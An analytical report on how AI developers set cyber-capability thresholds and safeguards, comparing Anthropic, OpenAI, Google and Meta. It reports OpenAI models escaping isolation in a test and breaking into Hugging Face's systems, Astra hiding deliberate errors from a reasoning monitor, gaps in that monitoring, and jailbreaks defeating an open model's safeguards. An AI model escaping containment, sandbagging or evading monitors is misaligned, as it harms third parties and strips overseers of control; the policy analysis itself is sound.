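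It is also unclear whether the rule on high-uplift flaws still applies. Anthropic says that Opus 5 permits vulnerability discovery in source code at every level of access, and gives no upper limit on difficulty. But it also says the classifiers still aim to block the high-risk category for ordinary users, and the July list included finding high-uplift flaws in that category. The simplest reading is that, for source code, Anthropic no longer considers whether other models could find the flaw. A rule based on the type of code would be easier for a classifier to apply, since it can usually detect what kind of code the user has supplied.

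Security professionals who were still blocked could apply to the Cyber Verification Program. When Opus 5 came out, the program could lift blocks on bug bounty work and vulnerability research, and business customers could also apply to have blocks on penetration testing lifted.

### Fable 5.1: stronger, but less restricted

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September without tighter cyber limits, even though its underlying model, Mythos 5.1, did at least as well as Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber tests. Anthropic let all Fable 5.1 users search source code and updated the classifiers so that they caught fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch.

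Part of the explanation may be that the new model had improved mainly at tasks that stayed blocked. On OSS-Fuzz, it produced complete exploits for 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5, but it found flaws at a slightly lower rate, 78.7%. It may still have been better at finding them. Three models have now scored within two percentage points of each other on this test, which may mean that the remaining targets are too hard for all of them or that the test can no longer separate strong models.

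Keeping the block would also have denied attackers very little, because by September anyone could use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws, and it was about as good at finding them as the model behind Fable 5.1. Anthropic does not give this as its reason, but it follows from the high-uplift rule, since Opus 5 is itself a widely available model.

Setting a model's limits only by comparing it with other available models can be dangerous. Once one model is allowed to do something, allowing the next model to do it adds little risk, and the same will be true of the model after that. A developer could take many small steps, each easy to justify, and end up with limits it would never have chosen at the start. The developer therefore also needs to judge whether the overall level of access is safe.

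Among models available at the same time, the more capable ones had stricter limits, even while Anthropic was relaxing limits from one release to the next. Anthropic expected Fable 5.1's safeguards to trigger more often than Opus 5's because it had given Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin to account for its greater cyber skill. Sonnet 5, the weakest of the three, had the lightest safeguards, which did not reliably block searches of binaries.

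A two-part rule best fits these decisions. Anthropic blocks a type of task if it helps attackers more than defenders, and it is willing to block more doubtful work along with those tasks when the model is stronger, though better classifiers reduce how much it needs to block. Under this rule, a stronger model would have more doubtful work blocked than weaker models from the same period, but not necessarily a longer list of forbidden tasks.

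The same exception carries more risk on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 5. A user can find a flaw with the model's help and then try to get an exploit for it. With Opus 5, both the safeguards and the model's own limitations make this harder. The model behind Fable 5.1 completed 98% of the trials in Anthropic's Firefox exploit test, so preventing this misuse depends almost entirely on the safeguards.

Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives users no uplift on cyber tasks compared with Opus 4.8. The classifiers fired consistently in all its cyber tests, and on most of Anthropic's products the blocked requests then go to Opus 4.8. The conclusion is reasonable for exploits, provided nobody gets past the classifiers. It is harder to accept for finding flaws in source code, because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to do that itself, and the underlying model found flaws in about twice as many OSS-Fuzz targets as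 Opus 4.8.

### Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic kept the same basic arrangement for Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2's classifiers block high-risk tasks such as penetration testing and exploit generation. In early testing, they blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1's, and Anthropic says they are just as robust. If so, most of the drop probably came from better classifiers, though the 60% figure doesn't show how many of the avoided blocks would have been mistakes.

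Blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5, but blocked cyber requests still go to the older Opus 4.8. This is probably because Opus 5 is close to Mythos 5 at finding security flaws, so using it as the fallback could provide some of the capability the block is meant to withhold. However, each time Anthropic improves Fable without updating the fallback, honest users whose requests are wrongly blocked lose more by being switched to the older model.

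Opus 5.5 is weaker than Mythos 5.2 at finding known flaws. With its safeguards off, it found 81.3% of those in Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test, according to Pogorelec. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. This supports treating the Opus line as a step below Fable and Mythos, but only for this skill. The test doesn't measure exploit development, where Opus 5 had been furthest behind.

Access for vetted users has widened over the same period. In September the Cyber Verification Program did not yet include Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic advised security workers to use Opus 5 through the programme if Fable 5.1 blocked their tasks. By November organisations could apply directly for access to Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model. This wider access makes Fable's strict defaults easier to defend, at least for users who can qualify.

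### What the scaling policy requires

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its framework for the most serious risks from its models. Under the policy, Anthropic commits to test models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish its findings. It also publishes Risk Reports that cover all its models together.

The thresholds that Anthropic applies in its system cards cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, and the automation of AI research, but not cyberattacks. So the policy, as Anthropic applies it, doesn't set a level of hacking skill at which a model must get stronger safeguards, and it doesn't require the limits on Fable.

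Anthropic handles biological and chemical risks differently from cyber risks. A model reaches the first biological and chemical threshold if it can significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached this threshold and applies the matching protections, including real-time classifiers, controls on who can get exemptions, and security against theft of the model.

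The two cyber tiers are in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which explains how Anthropic meets its obligations under laws such as California's AI transparency act and the European Union's AI Act. The tiers help Anthropic decide what protections a model needs before a broad release. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier, as it had Mythos 5, and again added extra safeguards to the public version because of the test results. It said the model was getting closer to the upper tier, but that it had not yet seen the model develop new kinds of attack.

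This freedom let Anthropic restrict Mythos Preview without first showing that it had crossed a formal line, and allow source-code searches on a new model 45 days after launching Fable 5. But the company could also use that freedom to relax its limits under commercial pressure, and the scaling policy has no cyber threshold that outsiders could hold it to.

Written thresholds still leave much to judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Anthropic's decisions about close cases under the scaling policy "a function of vibes". He says the company collects data, sees that the numbers have gone up, and decides whether the model has crossed a line. He thinks most of these decisions are good, but for biology he wants to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The same question applies to the cyber tiers, because Anthropic's summary of them in the Fable 5.1 system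 card refers to autonomy and "novel offensive capability development" but gives no test score that would move a model from one tier to the other.

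## How OpenAI and Google tie safeguards to capability thresholds

OpenAI and Google have described levels of cyber capability in advance and committed to stronger safeguards for models that reach them. Anthropic's scaling policy, as the company applies it, has no such level for cyberattacks. In 2026 OpenAI built a model that reached its top level, which put its rules to a hard test.

### High and Critical

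OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two thresholds for cyber capability.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Develop zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
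| Type of risk | More of the threats that already exist | A new kind of threat with no ready precedent |
| When safeguards must be ready | Before release, and before large-scale use inside OpenAI | During development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model |
| First model | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what protections a Critical model would need, so its rule was to "halt further development" of any such model until it had specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had a model that capable.

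The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High threshold vague and warned that AI could give human attackers an enormous boost before it automated anything. But OpenAI's wording gives automation only as an example of how a model might remove bottlenecks, so a model that greatly boosted human attackers could still count as High. The post also said the Critical threshold sounded extremely high, but OpenAI had a model that met it less than 17 months later.

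OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, to estimate what a skilled attacker could do with it. The company decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold, but those scores don't settle the question. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, weighs all the evidence and can ask for deeper study. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy.

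OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without consulting them. A committee of the board can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The wording of the thresholds is public and fixed, but everyone who judges whether a model has crossed one works for OpenAI or sits on its board.

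### From GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyber, and the company called its approach precautionary. At the same time, OpenAI began a pilot of Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals could verify their identity online, and a business could request access for a whole team. Security researchers who needed a more capable or permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

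At first, OpenAI checked for risk at the account level, so a developer whose work looked suspicious could lose access to the new model and have to join Trusted Access to get it back. The company said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases, and hoped that very few users would need to join.

By 10 February, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments with the release. OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). A violation could cost the company millions of dollars, which gives the framework more force than a voluntary promise, at least if the authorities are willing to act. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the laws of California and the European Union, but the Preparedness Framework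 remains the basis for its decisions.

OpenAI also rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but gave it stronger safeguards than GPT-5.3-Codex. It added the classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and used automated attackers to find universal jailbreaks so it could block them. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February. The High rating therefore sets a minimum level of safeguards. Two models with that rating can have quite different limits, so a user can't tell from the rating alone what a model will refuse.

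### The Hugging Face incident

These safeguards mostly concerned people who might misuse a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models attacked another company during a test.

OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the full extent of their cyber skills. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

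Screening user requests doesn't address this problem, because the models had a legitimate task and went beyond it. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. But developers have to remove safeguards to measure dangerous skills, so a model may be most able to do damage during the research stage.

The Preparedness Framework had warned that a model able to escape OpenAI's isolation and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. But OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest, and had not covered every training run and test in which a model could use tools. After the incident, OpenAI paused research in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet, and checked each job before letting it resume.

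### How OpenAI decided on Astra

Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. In early August, a few days of internal tests showed a large improvement in its cyber skills. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability, and it announced this the next day.

OpenAI immediately tightened security around its Astra model and paused only the Astra work that did not meet the new requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

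But the April 2025 wording was "halt", not "slow". OpenAI could reply that it had not yet found the model to be Critical, and that under the framework, staff should start on safeguards early when a model looks likely to cross a threshold. That is a fair reading of the text, but it fits less well with the rule's purpose, which was to stop work on a Critical model until OpenAI had decided what protection was enough. OpenAI was still deciding this while some Astra training and testing continued.

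On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond the current version of its framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. OpenAI had expected to finish an update before it needed the Critical rules, but had to apply them while revising them.

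Only some of OpenAI's delays came from the Astra finding. After the Hugging Face incident, the company paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The pause included some of Astra's training. OpenAI held back larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reported that the company had also temporarily slowed its testing.

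OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It aims for the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, after the model had broken into a well-protected browser and operating system in supervised tests. OpenAI also said then that the safeguards were good enough for release, and it released the model on 3 September.

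Astra's delay came from OpenAI's admission, 25 days before the formal rating, that it was unsure, and the rating itself added no delay. If the company had waited for firm evidence, it would have done much of Astra's testing under weaker security. Thresholds are probably most useful when a developer acts on a reasonable suspicion that a model has crossed one, since thorough testing takes weeks and the model may be dangerous in the meantime.

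### What OpenAI is trying to prevent

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists three catastrophic scenarios for cyber misuse:

- An attacker develops an exploit that can spread by itself from machine to machine through a widely used system.
- An attack disrupts industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure.
- Intruders get deep into the international financial system and cause losses of many billions of dollars.

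For each one, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs to find flaws, write reliable exploits, combine the steps and keep an intrusion going. It considers both small groups and well-funded ones.

OpenAI judges risk across a whole operation or campaign to catch attackers who split a job into harmless-looking requests, including across different accounts or products. It now gives its monitors more context on users it considers high risk. It also looks for patterns in an account's behaviour, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together.

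Judging whole campaigns is the right aim, but it requires OpenAI to know which activity belongs to the same person. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one user without cutting off the whole business. However, the identifier is optional, and a careful attacker can spread the work across several accounts or across several companies' models, in which case no single developer can see the whole campaign.

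The scenarios also leave out most cybercrime. A gang that used Astra to extort money from small firms could do a lot of damage that still fell far short of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says its wider safeguards also cover lesser harms, but the thresholds that determine when it must slow down apply only to disasters.

### What the Critical rating added

For Astra, OpenAI kept the safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol and added others, some of which apply only inside the company. It encrypts Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and restricts who can use them, because a thief with a copy could run Astra with no safeguards. Before staff could use Astra-based models widely as coding agents, the models had to pass tests of whether they respect limits and then complete a period of restricted use. OpenAI also monitors all internal use in which Astra has access to tools, and the monitoring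 system can call in staff to stop the work.

The main addition for the public is misalignment monitoring, which checks for actions the user did not authorise. It analyses the model's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out as it works), its actions and the conversation. If it detects signs of a serious problem, such as Astra copying private data without permission, it can pause or end the task. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review what happened and let the work continue.

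The monitoring has gaps. The monitor runs alongside Astra instead of approving each action first, so Astra could do harm before the monitor reacts. Some API requests to OpenAI also lack a lasting conversation identifier, so for these the system can send an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation.

Astra is also better than earlier models at hiding its intentions in what it writes. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to get questions wrong on purpose and avoid detection. A monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it was weakest against the kind of model that most needs monitoring. Monitors that also see actions do better when the actions are plainly suspicious, and one caught every attack on a decoy target. The test shows what Astra can do when told to hide, but OpenAI found it less likely than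 GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules.

A third change is that OpenAI refuses most dual-use security requests from accounts it considers higher risk. This lets it avoid imposing its tightest limits on everyone, but a security researcher it wrongly flags could lose a lot of ordinary help.

OpenAI also released Astra's security skills in phases. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. Access through Daybreak Blue, the lower level of the trusted access programme, was to follow. Organisations apply for their teams, and individuals verify their identity. Individuals who don't turn on stronger account security get only standard access, because a criminal who took over a defender's account would gain the defender's permissions. OpenAI still monitors approved users and blocks some categories for them.

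Outside the programme, OpenAI restricts large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities and the development of chained exploits. It expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run, and warned that they might interrupt long tasks that had no obvious connection to security.

OpenAI has continued to address models' own behaviour since the Astra launch. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage of a model's life, from isolated environments during research to defences against misuse and misalignment after release.

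### One family, two ratings

On 22 September, OpenAI released two cheaper models in the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It used the same types of data and training as it had for Astra, but rated both models High and gave them the safeguards it had designed for GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out in the same month, so they offer the clearest available comparison of how the company's thresholds work. When exploiting recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time and Sol at most 5.5%, while Luna completed no challenges. The gap was narrower for finding flaws in such engines, where Astra scored 85.4% and Sol 66.3%. The exploit results matter more for the rating because the Critical threshold is mostly about turning unknown flaws into working attacks.

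GPT-6 Sol was also not clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at cyber tasks. OpenAI therefore kept its safeguards matched to its cyber skills, although it belonged to a newer generation. If OpenAI had set safeguards by release date or product name, GPT-6 Sol would probably have had the same ones as Astra.

The comparison also helps separate the effects of the rating from those of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI released all three models after the incident, when it had good reason to worry about its systems, yet it put the full set of extra protections only on Astra. The incident explains much of the new security in OpenAI's research environment, but the rating better explains the extra limits on Astra's users.

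Sol and Luna did benefit from some of the same work. Both resist jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI tests the models without their outer safeguards. "The same safeguards" means the same set of layers, though the layer inside the model had improved.

### Google's and Meta's thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to severely increase the expected harm. Google sets an alert threshold below that level to give itself time to prepare. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold in 2025. Google judged that the model had not reached the full level, but planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

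The alert serves a similar purpose to OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out Critical capability. An alert that a company has defined in advance is harder to ignore than OpenAI's warning, which depended on staff deciding that the results looked serious enough.

Google's level is closer to measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools, while OpenAI's Critical level describes what the model can do by itself. Uplift is nearer to what the public should care about, but it is harder to measure and can shrink as other tools improve. OpenAI's level is a more stable threshold because a model that can break into a hardened browser today will still be able to do it next year.

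Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected company network. Under the framework, Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable such an outcome. If the model would significantly help bring about the outcome but not uniquely enable it, Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk. OpenAI acknowledged that it drew partly on Meta's framework when choosing which risks to track.

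### Thresholds compared with Anthropic's approach

A company that sets a threshold commits to safeguards before it knows which product they will affect. When the Astra results came in, OpenAI had already published a document linking such results to stronger security, so anyone could compare its actions with the text. Without that rule, critics could not have argued that OpenAI should have halted development instead of slowing it.

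Anthropic's approach is much better at fine distinctions. It could let ordinary users of Opus 5 search source code while still blocking searches of compiled programs. OpenAI's High and Critical ratings are too broad to make that distinction, so the company has to make similarly detailed choices within each level. OpenAI also tuned its safeguards model by model, steadily strengthening them from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6 Sol. The companies therefore differ less than they appear to, though OpenAI tunes its safeguards above a written minimum and Anthropic's scaling policy has no comparable minimum for cyber.

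Both companies also consider what other developers have released. OpenAI's framework lets it reduce its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions make it harder to loosen limits quietly than if a company only compared each new model with those already available. But safeguards slightly stronger than a careless competitor's could still be weak.

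The biggest weakness in OpenAI's rules is in their safeguard requirements. One contributor to the online discussion *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* searched developers' frameworks and related research for numbers that companies commit to in advance. They found numbers for how capable a model must be before a company has to act, but none for how good the safeguards must then be.

OpenAI's framework requires staff to choose a measure of success for each safeguard, but the public standard is only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The full report behind the Astra decision is internal, partly because it contains details that could help attackers. Outsiders can check whether Astra met the published definition of Critical, but OpenAI has published no figure for how long Astra's safeguards should withstand a skilled attacker or how quickly the company should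 catch one who gets through. That leaves OpenAI's leaders with wide discretion when commercial pressure to release is likely to be strongest.

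## The case for wide access with monitoring

Critics of strict defaults think developers should let ordinary users do security work with the strongest models, while monitoring for abuse and responding quickly to it. Joshua Saxe's *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) gives the broadest version of this argument. The R Street Institute, a free-market US think tank, makes a similar case but pays more attention to smaller organisations.

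Everyone in this debate agrees that developers shouldn't help obvious criminals, but they disagree about requests that could come from either a penetration tester or a thief. Saxe's approach would allow most of these requests and rely on catching thieves afterwards.

### Why defenders might gain more

Saxe argues that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. They also control the software that attackers target, so they can check it with AI before releasing it.

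The R Street Institute gives the example of a bank and an attacker who use the same model to look for flaws in the bank's systems. The bank can run the model continuously on its own source code and permanently remove any flaw it finds. The institute thinks defenders have an edge even when everyone can read the code. Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that skilled engineers had missed for 27 years. Attackers could have used the flaw, but only the defenders could remove it.

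Saxe also thinks the best attackers need AI less than defenders do. He says a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it likes, as anyone who has hired penetration testers knows. Defenders, in his view, are losing, so they have a strong reason to adopt new tools quickly. He points out that AI has been able to help with scams and impersonation for a few years but hasn't transformed how attackers work.

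This is a good argument about the most skilled attackers, but it doesn't account for the number of attacks. Harm rises if a model lets many more people attack, or lets the same team attack ten times as many companies, even though experts could already have broken into any one of them. Defenders' motivation is also less reassuring than it sounds, because many organisations haven't fixed weaknesses they could have fixed without AI. Saxe lists logins with no second check and old software with known flaws among the weaknesses that let attackers into most networks.

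The R Street Institute also objects to how access is allocated. Project Glasswing favoured large, well-known organisations at first, and OpenAI's first group of vetted defenders included many of the same ones. Smaller organisations had to wait. The institute worries that a system like this rewards companies for staying on good terms with officials instead of building better products. It also notes that the US government's June directive, which was meant to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, shut out American defenders too.

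Anthropic has since dealt with part of this criticism, because the bank in the example can now search its own source code without special approval.

### What monitoring can catch

A developer that relies on monitoring answers doubtful requests and then looks at what the user does over hours or days, which gives it more context than a single request would. For example, a security tester usually works on one client's systems, while a criminal may try dozens of unrelated companies. Honest users also lose nothing unless the developer wrongly suspends them.

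Saxe expects attackers to avoid closed models, where dedicated teams can watch and block them. An attacker can instead run an open-weight model privately and train it further for attacks. If most serious attackers do this, looser limits on Claude or GPT would mainly help defenders.

But attackers avoid closed models partly because of the blocking, which Saxe wants to cut back. If a developer removed the blocks from a model much more capable than any open one, some attackers would probably use it despite the risk of detection.

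Monitoring also works better against long attacks than short ones. A developer that notices an intrusion after two days can ban the account and may prevent the rest of the attack. If the user needed only one exploit, the ban comes too late because the user already has the code.

It would also become harder to tell whether the policy was working. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* warns that defenders may learn less about sophisticated attackers as those attackers stop using developer-hosted models. If Saxe is right about where attackers go, a developer that detects little abuse on its own service can infer very little from that about abuse elsewhere.

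### Two claims to test separately

The case for wide access combines two claims, and either could be true without the other:

- **Benefits keep up with harms.** A stronger model helps defenders at least as much as it helps attackers.
- **Restricting one model changes little.** Attackers can get similar help from another model.

Applied to the blocking cutoff, the first claim is that the harm from blocking honest users grows as fast as the harm from helping attackers. If that is true, a developer should avoid tightening its limits even if it has the only strong model in the world. The second claim is that helping attackers does little harm to begin with, which would mean the limits achieve little even on a model that mostly helps attackers.

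### Marginal risk

The second claim depends on marginal risk, which is the expected harm with a model available minus the expected harm without it. If attackers would cause 100 units of harm using other tools and 110 once the new model is available, the marginal risk is 10.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues applied this idea to open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued for judging an open model's risk relative to that of closed models and existing technology such as web search.

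Anthropic uses the same comparison in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale gives each jailbreak four scores:

- how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools
- how many kinds of task it works on
- how easily someone can turn it into an attack
- how easily attackers can find the technique

In the Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that would have counted as severe in December 2021 now gets zero for the first score. That zero ends the rating, so the jailbreak gets the lowest grade, "Informational", however easy it is to use.

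The same reasoning supports loosening a model's limits as public tools catch up, but applying it to whole models has two problems. First, scanners detect Log4Shell specifically, whereas an open-weight model that matches a closed model's average score may still miss many of the flaws the closed model finds. Second, marginal risk can fall because the world has become more dangerous. When criminals get a free model as good as Fable, Fable adds less to what they can do, but their victims are no safer.

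### How far open-weight models trail

The R Street Institute's most striking evidence for the second claim comes from Aisle, a startup that helps companies fix vulnerabilities. Aisle ran eight cheap open-weight models on the code where Mythos Preview had found its best-known flaws. All eight, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, detected the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. But Aisle gave the models the relevant code. Someone starting with an entire operating system would first have to work out where to look, which is often much of the job.

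Comparisons across many tasks are more informative. The research group Epoch AI publishes a cyber version of its capabilities index, which combines results from different tests into one score. To estimate the lag, it takes the best open-weight model's score and checks when the best closed models scored about the same. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months as of May.

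The UK institute AISI ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. It gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). AISI later tested a newer open-weight model on different simulated networks in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

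| Test | Open-weight model | Similar closed model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, combined index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
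| AISI, newer networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 5 months |

These estimates agree fairly well, considering how different the tests are. AISI found a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models have caught up somewhat. It also thinks its July tests slightly underestimated open models, because it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of each model.

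The gap between the two models is much larger for some skills than for others, which the average does not show. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit them, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a third test, with a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 exploit tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

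So by August, stopping a closed model from finding ordinary flaws did very little to hinder attackers, but exploit writing was still a valuable capability to deny them. This fits Anthropic's decision to let everyone search source code for flaws but keep blocking exploits.

Open models are also cheap and poorly protected. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic published the paper and competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models.

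Z.ai did take some precautions. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in mid-August that Z.ai would at first give GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. The model was widely available before the end of the month.

Restricting a model makes a difference, but the effect wears off as open-weight models catch up. In June, Tom Uren (2026) argued in a security newsletter that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot. That goes too far if attackers have to wait four to seven months for an equivalent.

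### What a head start is worth

Supporters of restriction reply that defenders can use those months to fix flaws. AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Fasano and colleagues say that Glasswing gave trusted defenders a head start before attackers had a similar model.

Saxe and the R Street Institute would answer that a few hundred approved organisations can't fix as many flaws as everyone could. To see when that would make wide access safer, suppose the new AI model can find N flaws. With restricted access, vetted defenders fix r of them per month, and attackers get an equivalent model after L months. With wide access, defenders fix w per month, but attackers can start looking for flaws immediately. We can measure the danger in flaw-months, where one flaw-month is one unfixed flaw that attackers can find for one month.

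With wide access, the number of exposed flaws falls steadily from N to zero over N/w months. On a graph, that is a triangle with an area of N²/(2w). Under restriction, nothing is exposed for the first L months. After that, N − rL flaws remain, and the exposure is (N − rL)²/(2r). Restriction leads to less exposure when:

**L > (N/r) × (1 − √(r/w))**

The table uses invented figures, with N = 1,000.

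| Fixes per month under restriction (r) | Fixes per month with wide access (w) | Lead needed for restriction to do better |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 250 | 3.7 months |
| 40 | 250 | 15 months |
| 100 | 110 | 0.5 months |

With a real lag of around six months, restriction does better in the first and third cases, and wide access does better in the second. So the result depends heavily on how many more fixes wide access would produce. If something other than access to a strong model is limiting how much defenders can fix, w will be close to r, and even a short head start will favour restriction.

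The model understates the case for wide access by assuming that attackers would use the closed model despite the monitoring and would find every flaw at once. It also assumes that the developer never widens access, even after attackers have caught up. Changing that last assumption would strengthen the case for restriction, because the remaining flaws would then disappear faster.

A fix also has to reach users before it protects them. Ament, Edelman and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could exploit Firefox flaws after the fixes became public but before users received the update (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026).

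### Whether defenders turn access into fixes

The best results come from companies that fix their own products. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. In October, Microsoft fixed more flaws than in any earlier full year and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Luke Emberson of Epoch AI counted about 1,300 serious flaws disclosed across notable organisations in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

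This supports the claim that benefits rise with capability. But Palo Alto Networks, Oracle and Microsoft are large companies with security staff, and they could get strong models through restricted programmes. Their results support trusted access at least as much as wide access.

Results are much weaker for open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records, with only 217 marked as fixed. Over the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) brought the count to a wider audience.

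Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) gives a fuller picture for the same date, 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

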